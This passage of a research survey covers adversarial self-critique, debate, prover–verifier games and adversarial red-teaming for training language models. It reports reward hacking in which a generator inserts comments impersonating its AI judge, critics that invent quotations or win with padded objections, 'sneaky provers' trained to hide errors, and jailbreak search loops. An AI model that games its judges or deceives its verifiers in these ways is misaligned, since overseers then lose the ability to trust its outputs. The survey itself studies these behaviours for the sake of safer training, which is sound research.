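The main comparison is with FactTune-FS, a method that checks every claim. Both methods were trained on biographies of 120 people and tested on 50 others. FactScore is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports.

| Qwen3-8B, eight sentences | True claims | False claims | FactScore | Verifier calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | – |
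| Training on a fixed reward model | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | – |
| Checking every claim | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC used less than a fifth as many verifier calls. Checking four objections to each of 1,200 biographies takes 4,800 calls per round, whereas checking 30 claims in each would take 36,000. This count excludes the compute used to run and train the critic, so it overstates the overall saving when lookups take little compute. The reduction in calls is also smaller for shorter texts, falling from 5.7-fold to 4.4-fold for four-sentence biographies.

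The gain in accuracy is less certain. RLAC's biographies contained 0.8 fewer false claims on average, but also 0.8 fewer true ones, so part of the higher FactScore comes from saying less. Wu and colleagues repeated the training three times on a smaller model with 4 billion parameters. RLAC averaged 0.831 and full checking 0.793, and each varied by about 0.016 between runs. If the larger model's runs vary as much, its gap of 0.022 could be luck. FactScore was also both the verifier and the test, so neither method's score shows whether the model learned to exploit FactScore's mistakes. In a further trial on medical conditions, RLAC had a FactScore of 0.955 against 0.945 and also produced more true claims.

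Checking everything also has a weakness, because a program must first split the text into separate claims, and it may count the same fact several times towards the score. Wu and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the Hong Kong entertainer Aaron Kwok, which could yield seven claims, six of them variations on the fact that he is a singer and an actor.

### Tests for programs

Nobody can test a program on every input it might receive, whatever the budget, so the critic writes one input meant to break the generator's program. The critic doesn't supply the correct output, so the verifier runs a reference solution on the same input and compares the two programs' outputs. Wu and colleagues had a Qwen coding model write the reference solutions and kept only those that passed the dataset's existing tests.

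In one problem, a program had to resize a grid of pixels and fill any new area with empty pixels. The generator's program returned an entirely empty grid. Before training, the critic proposed a test that resized an already empty grid, which could not expose the mistake. After training, it proposed a test that enlarged a filled two-by-two grid to three-by-three.

| Average of nine programming scores (%) | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
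|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.8 | 55.1 |
| Training on a fixed reward model | 49.1 | 55.3 |
| Training on the existing tests | 52.3 | 55.9 |
| RLAC | 53.2 | 56.6 |

RLAC's advantage over the existing tests is under one point, but it trained on 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000 and ran 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million. This is good evidence that well-chosen tests can replace many routine ones, but weaker evidence that they produce a model that writes better code.

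### Why the critic has to keep learning

Wu and colleagues also froze the critic and trained only the generator. In a separate test, they kept training the critic but replaced the verifier's verdicts with random ones.

| Qwen3-4B, eight sentences | True claims | False claims | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.62 | 12.08 | 0.619 |
| RLAC | 21.58 | 4.84 | 0.817 |
| Frozen critic | 17.77 | 3.77 | 0.825 |
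| Random verdicts | 19.84 | 12.83 | 0.607 |

The generator trained against a frozen critic scored slightly higher on FactScore, but it did so by making fewer claims, including fewer true ones than before training. The generator whose critic kept learning made more true claims and fewer false ones. A measure of accuracy can therefore be misleading when the model chooses how much to write.

The generator learned to avoid what the frozen critic usually detected. By the end, about 81% of the frozen critic's objections were to true claims, compared with about 60% for the co-trained critic. Similarly, when the generator wrote programs, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the co-trained critic's share stayed above 39%.

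Training against a critic improved the finished programs only slightly. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, the model solved 150 (91.5%) before training, 151 (92.1%) after training with the frozen critic and 153 (93.3%) after training with the co-trained one. The falling detection rate is better evidence for co-training than the two more problems solved than with the frozen critic.

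### Planting errors on purpose

In RLAC, the critic depends on the generator to make mistakes. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to make them. Their Self-Play Critic (SPC) learns to judge single steps in mathematical reasoning, and its opponent rewrites a correct step so that it contains a subtle error. Both start as copies of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and each is first fine-tuned on PRM800K, a collection of reasoning steps that people labelled as right or wrong.

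Answer keys usually don't cover the intermediate steps of a solution, so Chen and colleagues used another model, the solver, to test whether a step altered by the error writer was really wrong. The solver finished the problem several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They accepted the pair only if the solver succeeded at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. The critic then judged the altered step. If it caught the error, it got +1 and the error writer got −1, and if it missed the error, the rewards were reversed. The error writer was also penalized for alterations that didn't stop the solver from succeeding. The critic's training data included correct steps too, so it couldn't succeed by rejecting everything.

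After two rounds, the critic's average accuracy on ProcessBench, a test with human labels, had risen from 70.8% to 77.7%. Nearly all of the gain came in the first round, which brought accuracy to 76.8%. By then the error writer was beating the updated critic only 13% of the time, and training on those games lowered accuracy to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues instead matched the newer error writer with the older critic, which it beat 33% of the time, and training on those games raised accuracy to 77.7%. Text GANs and GAD had a similar problem when the discriminator was too strong, because an opponent that nearly always loses provides few useful examples.

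SPC uses its critic only while the solver is working on a problem, not to train the solver. The critic checks each step, and the solver retries a rejected step up to five times. This raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a set of 500 MATH problems from 47.0% to 54.5%. Sampling five complete solutions and taking the most common answer did about as well, at 55.6%, and combining the two methods reached 62.8%.

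### Critics that write the marking scheme

In another group of methods, the critic writes a rubric, a set of criteria for judging an answer, before it sees the answer. A separate judge then scores the answer against the rubric. A fixed rubric becomes less useful over time, because once every answer meets its criteria, all answers get the same score. *EvoRubrics* (2026) gives this as the reason for training the rubric writer along with the policy.

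*Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* describes a simple reward for the writer. Take a pair of answers to one question, one presumed better than the other. The rubric earns 1 if it leads a small frozen judge to score the better answer higher, and 0 otherwise. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, use the size of the gap instead:

$$0.7\,\big[J(x,r,y^+)-J(x,r,y^-)\big]+0.3\,F(r)$$

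Here $J$ is the judge's score between 0 and 1 under rubric $r$, $y^+$ is the better answer, and $F$ is 1 if the rubric has the correct format. If the judge gives the two answers 0.8 and 0.5, a well-formed rubric earns 0.51. If its criteria are so vague that both answers get 0.6, the rubric earns 0.30.

In EvoLM, one 8-billion-parameter model writes both the answers and the rubrics, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model is the judge. Training alternates between answering and rubric writing every 50 steps. Li and colleagues use no human preferences and build preference pairs from the model's own outputs in three ways. The first pairs a current answer with one from 20 to 100 training steps earlier and treats the newer one as better. The second has the model guess the question from a good answer and respond to its slightly wrong guess, and treats that response as worse. In the third, the better answer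 is one the model wrote when given a rubric.

This method is only partly adversarial. The rubric writer is rewarded for telling two answers apart rather than for making the policy fail, so the policy can score well at the same time. The pressure comes from the policy's improvement, which makes old criteria too easy, so the writer has to find new ones.

The trained model averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks. It averaged 66.7% with rubrics from OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1 and 67.5% with rubrics from its own untrained version, so training the rubric writer added about 1.8 points. Alternating between training the rubric writer and training the policy made less difference. In the experiments with the simpler reward, co-training reached 69.5%, compared with 68.4% to 68.7% when the rubric writer finished its training before the policy began.

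A small judge is enough because the rubrics come to contain much of the solution. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes how the rubrics changed for one problem about the area of a rectangle. They mostly checked the outcome early in training, but later listed the equations a correct solution should contain, such as $y=24-x$ and $A=24x-x^2$, so the judge only had to look for them. Across 100 prompts, the share of criteria with concrete expected values rose from 10% to 18%.

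### The four designs compared

| | Critique-RL | RLAC | SPC | EvoLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who generates | A fixed model that answers and revises | The model in training | A writer of wrong steps | The model in training |
| Who criticises | A second model from the same base | A second model from the same base | A second model from the same base | The same model, as rubric writer |
| Shared weights | No | No | No | Yes |
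| Who adjudicates | An answer key | A Wikipedia lookup, or a run of the program | A solver's success rate | A frozen judge, on pairs with a presumed winner |
| Generator's reward | None | The alleged fault isn't real | A real error that the critic misses | A high score under the rubric |
| Critic's reward | Correct verdicts and right revisions | The alleged fault is real | Correct verdicts on steps | A wide gap between the two answers |

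Only RLAC fully fits the definition of adversarial self-critique, because SPC's generator earns reward for hiding faults and EvoLM's critic earns no reward for the generator's failures. RARO's discriminator also shares weights with the policy, but it earns reward for picking out the demonstration, whether or not it can identify a fault.

### False objections

The adjudicator row matters most because false objections are common. About 60% of the objections from RLAC's co-trained critic concerned true claims, partly because its instructions require it to name one error in every biography, even those that have none. The verifier rejected these objections, so the generator was not penalized for them. If the critic's objections had been final, most of the generator's penalties would have been for true statements, and the safest response would have been to leave out whatever attracted objections.

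False objections were a particular problem early in training. The untrained critic wrongly denied that Amina Wadud is a prominent Islamic scholar based in the United States. The trained critic instead found a real error in the claim that she had led a prayer in a major American mosque, since the prayer took place in a church hall. During the early phase, the generator's FactScore fell slightly, from 0.653 to 0.641, before rising. A weak critic can therefore slow training even when a verifier corrects it, because a biography with real errors passes whenever the critic picks the wrong claim.

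Wu and colleagues never removed the adjudicator entirely, but they did one run with random verdicts. FactScore ended at 0.607, no better than before training. Letting the critic judge its own objections might give a worse result, because the critic would repeat the same mistakes instead of just adding noise, and the generator could learn to exploit them.

Cooperative critics make false objections too. OpenAI reported that CriticGPT sometimes described bugs that didn't exist. To measure how much wrong verdicts reduced accuracy, Xi and colleagues told the system which first answers were wrong, so that the critic only had to help fix them. Accuracy on MATH rose by 4.7 points for both model sizes, even though these critics had been trained specifically to give correct verdicts.

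Rewarding a critic for approving correct work helps, but it doesn't fix the balance between missed errors and false alarms. After SPC's first round, the critic caught 86% of the wrong steps in the PRM800K test, up from 74%, but also rejected 41% of the correct ones, up from 32%. The second round lowered false alarms to 25% and detection to 77%. On a test of longer reasoning by stronger models, the first round instead made the critic less likely to object to anything.

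SPC also shows why it is important to confirm that altered steps are errors. At the start, only 21.5% of the altered steps stopped the solver. If Chen and colleagues had labelled every alteration as an error, they would have taught the critic to reject many harmless steps. When they penalised the error writer for harmless alterations, its success rate eventually reached 33.6%, but without the penalty it fell to 12.1%.

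### Shared blind spots

A verifier that checks only the critic's objections can reject false ones, but it will miss any error the critic misses. If a model has wrongly learned that Curie was born in 1869, a critic that starts from the same model has probably learned the same date and won't object to it. The generator will then be rewarded despite the error, which the verifier would have caught if it had checked every claim.

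Training can reduce this problem without removing it. A critic can learn that exact dates in biographies of obscure people are often wrong without knowing the right dates, and the verifier would reward it for objecting to them. RLAC's high FactScore suggests that its critic found many errors in text from a model with the same initial knowledge. The remaining three false claims per biography could be blind spots or errors that the generator had not yet learned to avoid.

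Xi and colleagues' results are also consistent with this worry. During training on school mathematics, their critics correctly judged roughly 85% to 95% of right answers but only about 55% to 70% of wrong ones. The critic and the generator came from the same base model, so both may have gone wrong on the same problems. But wrong answers also tend to come from harder problems, which a critic from an unrelated model might have struggled with too.

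Wu and colleagues tested a related risk in the programming experiment, where the generator, the critic and the writer of the reference solutions all came from the Qwen family. When they replaced the reference solutions with ones from OpenAI's GPT-4o, the average score barely changed, from 56.6% to 56.5%. This eases the concern about the verifier, but the critic was still a Qwen model and may have overlooked the same bugs as the generator. A direct test would be to train the same generator against two equally skilled critics, one from its own family and one from another, and count the errors each critic missed.

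The risk is greatest when the critic writes the rubric and shares the policy's weights. If the model has learned a wrong method for the rectangle problem, its rubric may list the wrong equations, and the judge will reward answers that contain them. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) notes that telling two given answers apart is a different aim from being faithful to the task. A criterion about length, for example, could rank a pair correctly yet be irrelevant to the question. A stronger judge may not help, since *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) warns that a language model comparing answers can misjudge those whose quality it can't verify, such as complex code.

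EvoLM's rule that newer answers are better makes its training partly circular. If the policy's answers happen to grow longer, the newer answer in each pair will usually be the longer one, so rubrics that reward length will do well and the policy will write even longer answers. This loop doesn't seem to have done serious damage in EvoLM, because scores rose on mathematics and programming benchmarks with known answers. The evidence is weaker where no answer key exists. The trained rubrics agreed with experts' rubrics about which of two answers was better 58% of the time on health questions and 59% on research questions, compared with 53% and 51% for GPT-4.1's rubrics. Guessing would get about 50%.

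Keeping part of the grading process fixed is a partial remedy. *EvoRubric* (2026) also trains one model to write both answers and rubrics, but every answer must still satisfy a permanent set of base criteria, and the models that vet new criteria and grade answers never change. This limits how far the standard can drift, but it can't correct a fault in the base criteria or reveal one that both the rubric writer and the grader miss. Debate and prover–verifier games try to expose such faults by having models argue for or against an answer in front of a judge.

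## What is gained by training copies of a model to argue with or mislead each other?

RLAC's critic made many false objections, but a verifier could reject them by looking up each claim. Many questions can't be checked this way, so a judge has to decide from what the two sides say. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models for this situation by having copies of a model argue in front of a person. In later games, the players try to mislead each other instead.

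### The rules of debate

Two agents receive a question and take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and both learn by self-play, in which the model plays against a copy of itself.

The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. As OpenAI explained when it announced the method, the agents can narrow their disagreement to simpler and simpler disputes until they reach a claim that the judge can check. Suppose the question is the total of a million numbers, and the judge has time to look at only one. Alice gives a total and Bob disputes it, so Alice has to give a subtotal for each half of the list. If her total is false, at least one subtotal must be false. Bob picks a half with a false subtotal, and Alice splits it again. After 20 rounds they reach a single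 number, which the judge checks against the list.

A debater who lies has to defend every part of the lie, while the opponent only needs to find one flaw. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes debate's central assumption as telling the truth being easier than lying. It asks whether this holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can accurately judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

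Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge working alone can handle questions in the class NP, where a correct answer comes with a short proof that is quick to check, as a completed sudoku does. With debate, the same judge can handle any question in PSPACE, which is probably much larger and contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A written proof would have to cover every possible reply, but if two perfect players play the game, the judge only has to see who won.

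The result assumes optimal play, which training may not produce. If Bob can't work out the subtotals himself, he won't know which half to challenge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on supervising advanced models should therefore focus on learning, not only on which answers a debate could certify.

Irving and colleagues' first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels, and the agents competed to convince it. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

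### Hidden stories and visible problems

Many of the early experiments with text also gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In the usual design, described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters can read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hasn't read, and they can show the judge certified quotations from it. Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half of the time.

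In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges more than consultancy did in this setting. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training the debaters on questions about such stories made the judge more accurate.

Some of this advantage came from the debaters finding the right passage, since it shrank when the judge could also read the story. In another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, weak judges saw the same information as the debaters on problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and debate offered little or no gain over consultancy.

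In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied which conditions make debate helpful when everything is visible. They didn't train any models. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the consultancy version, only the solver argued its case. The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

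| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more right ones. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct answers. Those judges also checked the solution less often after a critique, and tended to summarise the critique instead of testing it.

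Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Elasky and colleagues first wrote that the judge's own ability didn't predict where debate would help. They added mathematics problems in an update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), and concluded that the judge has to be above a certain level of capability.

Results with AI judges also may not carry over to people. If the finding in the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is right, experiments with weak AI judges underestimate how much debate would help a human judge.

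### Training a critic to protect the judge

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model can learn to produce answers that the AI judge wrongly accepts, which is a form of reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic could prevent this. The generator, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solved contest-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times and was not trained. The generator's reward was the share of these verdicts in its favour.

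In the debate version, the same policy also played the critic, which wrote an objection for the judge to read. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the generator, the generator earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy.

Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the generator's accuracy stayed near its peak.

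| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7 |
| Answer key | 77.3 |

Adding the critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. Lasting accuracy matters more than the 2-point higher peak, because a trainer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop. But the debate runs used a quarter of the usual learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. Slower training could therefore explain some of the stability, and a run without a critic at the same slow rate would show how much.

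The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its objections grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but left less room to explain a subtle error. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions didn't help, because it got more reward by objecting and soon learned to do so. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will teach players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

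When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the generator reply to the critic restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, perhaps because their untrained critics had not learned to bluff.

Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the generator became more accurate but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. The problems there were easier, and the model could solve most of them before training.

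In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, using an answer key that the critic couldn't see. The critic improved slowly, although one that only had to classify the solutions learned to do so well. Learning to recognise a correct solution was therefore easier than learning to convince the judge, which bears directly on whether truth has an advantage.

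### A sneaky prover and a small verifier

Another approach is to train the judge as well. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) to make solutions easier for people to check. They had found that training a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems made its solutions long and eventually almost unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to check each solution, became slower and less accurate.

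In the prover–verifier game, one model from the GPT-4 family plays two roles, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that convince a verifier, and the sneaky prover tries to write wrong ones that do. The verifier is a much smaller model, typically with a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Unlike unit tests or an answer key, it can make mistakes. Each round has three steps:

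1. Train a fresh copy of the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using an answer key and solutions from earlier provers.
2. Train a fresh copy of the prover in both roles against this verifier.
3. Add the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, to the verifier's training data for the next round.

The prover's reward depends on how far a solution scores above its group's average. A correct solution that scores 1.5 above average earns 1.5 in the helpful role and −1.5 in the sneaky role. A wrong solution that scores 0.5 above average earns −0.5 in the helpful role and 0.5 in the sneaky role. Any solution below average earns −1 in either role, so both provers have to be convincing.

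A different reward, which put correctness or incorrectness ahead of being convincing, worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. Discriminators can also rely on differences in style.

Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and its errors became subtler. The helpful prover's solutions became more accurate, and the contractors checked them faster and more reliably. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and substantially more often correct. But the helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

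They suggest avoiding the tax by letting a model reason in its own way and then write a separate proof for others to check. Kenton and colleagues' debaters work much like this, reasoning privately before giving a visible solution.

The contractors also found sneaky solutions from later in training harder to judge, though the researchers warn that this part of the study had design flaws. It is unclear how much the sneaky prover contributed to legibility, because the model trained only for correctness had no verifier either, so the comparison can't separate the sneaky prover's effect from that of the rest of the game. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust.

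### Deciding which criticism to accept

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, directed the deception at the solver. In their Critic-Discernment Game, the solver attempts a mathematics problem and a program checks its answer. If the answer is wrong, a helpful critic points out the mistake without giving the solution. If the answer is right, a misleading critic invents a mistake. The solver doesn't know which critic it is facing and has to decide whether to change its answer.

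| First answer → final answer | Solver's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | $1+\eta$ | 0 (misleading) |
| Right → wrong | $\eta$ | 1 (misleading) |
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 (helpful) |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 (helpful) |

The bonus $\eta$ rewards a correct answer on the first attempt. A solver would never fix its mistakes if it rejected all criticism, and it would lose its correct answers if it accepted all of it.

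After each round of games, the researchers fine-tuned each player on its successful outputs. A misleading criticism counted as successful only if it fooled the solver more than 75% of the time. They tested the game mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared it with three other training methods. One, called Expert Iteration, had no critics and fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions, with the same training budget. The other two each left out one of the critics.

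| Training | GSM8K (%) | MATH500 (%) | Error detection (F1) | Change after rechecking (points) | Long reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3 | 49.4 | 64.4 | +1.0 | 25.3 |
| Expert Iteration | 87.2 | 50.8 | 67.4 | +0.8 | 22.8 |
| No misleading critic | 84.9 | 51.1 | 68.9 | −0.5 | 29.4 |
| No helpful critic | 86.2 | 50.9 | 69.7 | −3.0 | 28.3 |
| Full game | 86.8 | 51.7 | 71.4 | +1.4 | 29.7 |

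The last three columns use MATH problems, and the models had further fine-tuning before the rechecking and long-reasoning tests. In ordinary problem solving, the game did no better than extra practice. Expert Iteration scored higher on GSM8K, and the game's 0.9-point lead on MATH500 is about five problems. The game's advantage was larger in finding errors, rechecking answers and long reasoning.

The misleading critic helped most with finding errors and rechecking, where the model has to recognise which of its steps are sound. It added only 0.3 points on long reasoning. A smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.1 points on GSM8K and 0.7 on MATH500 from the full game, and it scored higher on MATH500 after one round than after two.

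### A word game

In Adversarial Taboo, an attacker knows a hidden word and tries to make the defender say it without realising that it is the hidden word. The attacker can't say the word itself. If the word is "umbrella", the attacker might ask what the defender takes along in the rain. The defender loses if it answers "my umbrella" and wins if it announces that the hidden word is "umbrella". It also loses if it guesses wrong, and the game is a tie if the players run out of turns. The players' rewards add up to zero, and a program can decide the winner by searching for the word.

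In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this game improves reasoning in general. They first fine-tuned two open models on games played by GPT-4 to teach them the rules. Each model then played against a copy of itself, using a vocabulary of 50,000 common words, and trained on the winning side of each game. This training also included ordinary instruction data to preserve the model's general abilities. The scores below are averages over a general knowledge test and seven reasoning tests.

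| Training | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.17 | 54.21 |
| Imitating GPT-4's games | 50.22 | 55.45 |
| Imitation, then instruction data only | 51.20 | 55.80 |
| Imitation, then one round of self-play | 51.69 | 56.09 |
| Imitation, then three rounds of self-play | 52.58 | 56.75 |

LLaMA-2 gained 3.4 points in total, but only part of this came from self-play. After imitation, one round of self-play added 1.47 points, while training on the instruction data alone added 0.98. The corresponding gains for Baichuan-2 were 0.64 and 0.35. For both models, the instruction data alone thus produced more than half of the first round's gain. Later rounds raised the scores further, but Cheng and colleagues give no result for a model that imitated GPT-4 and then trained on only the instruction data for three rounds.

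Cheng and colleagues also trained LLaMA-2 on two guessing games with no adversary. It scored 47.79 after Twenty Questions and 48.78 after Guess My City, both lower than before any training. They take the comparison as evidence that the adversary matters. But imitating GPT-4's games of Twenty Questions had already lowered the score to 46.43, and self-play then raised it by 1.36 points, almost as much as the first round of Taboo did. The games also differ in their range of topics, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of competition. A better control would keep Taboo's words and conversations but reward both players when the defender guesses correctly.

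### Setting problems for an opponent

In proposer–solver training, one model writes problems and another tries to solve them. Zhang, Huang and colleagues at Cornell University introduced a version called PasoDoble in late 2025. Both models start from the same pretrained model and are briefly trained before the main phase begins. The proposer receives a passage from a collection of mathematical texts and writes a question and an answer. The solver attempts the question several times and earns reward when its answer matches the proposer's. The proposer earns more for questions that the solver often gets wrong and that differ from recent ones.

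This reward has a loophole, since a question with a wrong answer key also looks difficult. Zhang and colleagues therefore reward only questions that pass a validity check, and train the solver only on those. Some questions with wrong keys may still pass the check, because neither player has access to an independent answer.

Average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 26.8% to 39.6% for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 35.3% to 51.2% for a 4-billion-parameter one. These gains are much larger than those from the word game or the Critic-Discernment Game, but the starting models had no instruction training. The smaller model exceeded its starting accuracy within 20 training steps, so some of the improvement may come from learning how to present an answer. The researchers tested the starting models with four worked examples in the prompt and the trained models with none.

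### Competition or practice?

Playing a game produces thousands of new training examples, which could improve a model even if its opponent never learned. The most useful control for PasoDoble would be a frozen proposer that writes the same number of questions from the same texts. If the solver improved just as much with the frozen proposer, the benefit would come from the extra problems. If the solver stopped improving once the questions became easy, that would show the proposer has to adapt.

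Debate researchers have found conflicting evidence on whether training the critic helps. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, frozen critics did no better than having no critic, so they concluded that the critic must learn alongside the generator. They also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who found that optimising the critic added little. But Gould and colleagues selected the best of several outputs instead of training the models, so the critic had no chance to develop a lasting strategy.

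The evidence for training models to compete is strongest when the skill being tested is resisting an opponent. A critic kept an AI judge from approving wrong answers, and a misleading critic taught a solver to keep its correct answers. For ordinary problem solving, much of the improvement comes from practice on data the models generate themselves. Training an attacker and a defender against each other on harmful requests also aims to build resistance to an opponent.

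## How are models trained against prompts written to make them fail?

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon, but people keep finding wordings, called jailbreaks, that get past the refusals. A deliberate search for failures is called red-teaming. Adversarial training uses the prompts that red-teaming finds as training examples. The search then starts again, because the retrained model may still fail on other prompts.

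### The find-and-train loop

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the attacker and the defender are both language models. One round of training works as follows:

1. The attacker writes 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful behaviours, or 1,536 prompts in total.
2. The defender answers them, and a classifier judges which attacks succeeded.
3. The attacker learns from the results with a policy gradient like GRPO's.
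4. The updated attacker writes a new set of prompts and learns from those too.
5. The defender trains on pairs of replies. For each successful attack, it learns to favour a short refusal over its harmful answer.

The defender also trains on harmless requests, where it learns to favour a normal answer over a refusal. Otherwise it could defeat every attack by refusing everything.

The loop approximates Mądry's formula, so it can't correct a weakness the attacker never finds. It also can't correct a harmful answer that the classifier labels harmless, because the attacker gets no reward for it and the defender doesn't train on it.

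### People as attackers

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested the loop with human attackers. Their laboratory, Redwood Research, was interested in situations where a single failure could be catastrophic, so good average performance isn't enough. They used an injury in a story as a safe substitute for a catastrophe. A generator was given three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A classifier then estimated the probability that a character was injured in the new sentence. If the estimate was too high, the generator wrote another sentence. Adversarial training changed only the classifier.

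Contractors wrote passages that they believed contained an injury but that the classifier scored below 5%. GPT-3 then paraphrased these passages to produce more examples. In a third round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. Other people labelled every passage before the classifier trained on it, and they found an injury in only 46% of the handwritten training passages and 62% of the tool-assisted ones. Training on the contractors' judgments would therefore have taught the classifier many wrong labels.

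| Classifier | Time to fool it by hand | Time to fool it with the tool | Injuries missed in ordinary stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes | 2 of 2,447 |
| After all three rounds | 44 minutes | 26 minutes | 2 of 2,447 |

Training doubled the time contractors needed to fool the classifier, but the tool offset most of that gain. With the tool, they took 26 minutes to fool the final classifier, compared with 20 minutes to fool the original one by hand.

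The original classifier left almost no room for improvement on ordinary stories. Ziegler and colleagues had people label about 100,000 passages, and the classifier had missed only two injuries. They attribute much of this reliability to a strict cut-off, which rejected any sentence with an estimated injury risk above about 0.2%. The cut-off also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, but this hardly affected the quality of the stories because the generator could write another sentence.

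The contractors' successful attacks on the final classifier tended to be borderline cases that only implied an injury, but when the researchers used the same tool, they found passages that described injuries directly. The researchers also tried to fine-tune a language model to attack the classifier, but did not succeed.

### Models and search programs as attackers

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues used one language model to write prompts that made another produce offensive text. In one version, they trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, using a classifier for toxic language to provide the reward. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) notes that such methods train the attacker but leave the defender fixed.

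Multi-round Automatic Red-Teaming (MART), which Suyu Ge and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains an attacker model and a defender model in alternating rounds. It fine-tunes the attacker on the prompts that made the defender fail in the previous round. It then fine-tunes the defender on whichever of its own answers to the attacker's new prompts score well for safety and helpfulness.

The attacker can also be a search program. In 2024, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published HarmBench, a standard set of tests for attacks and defences, along with a training method called R2D2. R2D2's attacker uses the defender's gradients to choose which prompt tokens to change, much as Mądry's attack uses gradients to alter pixels. A complete search at every training step would take too long, so R2D2 keeps a pool of attack prompts and improves them a little at a time while the defender trains.

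### One model in both roles

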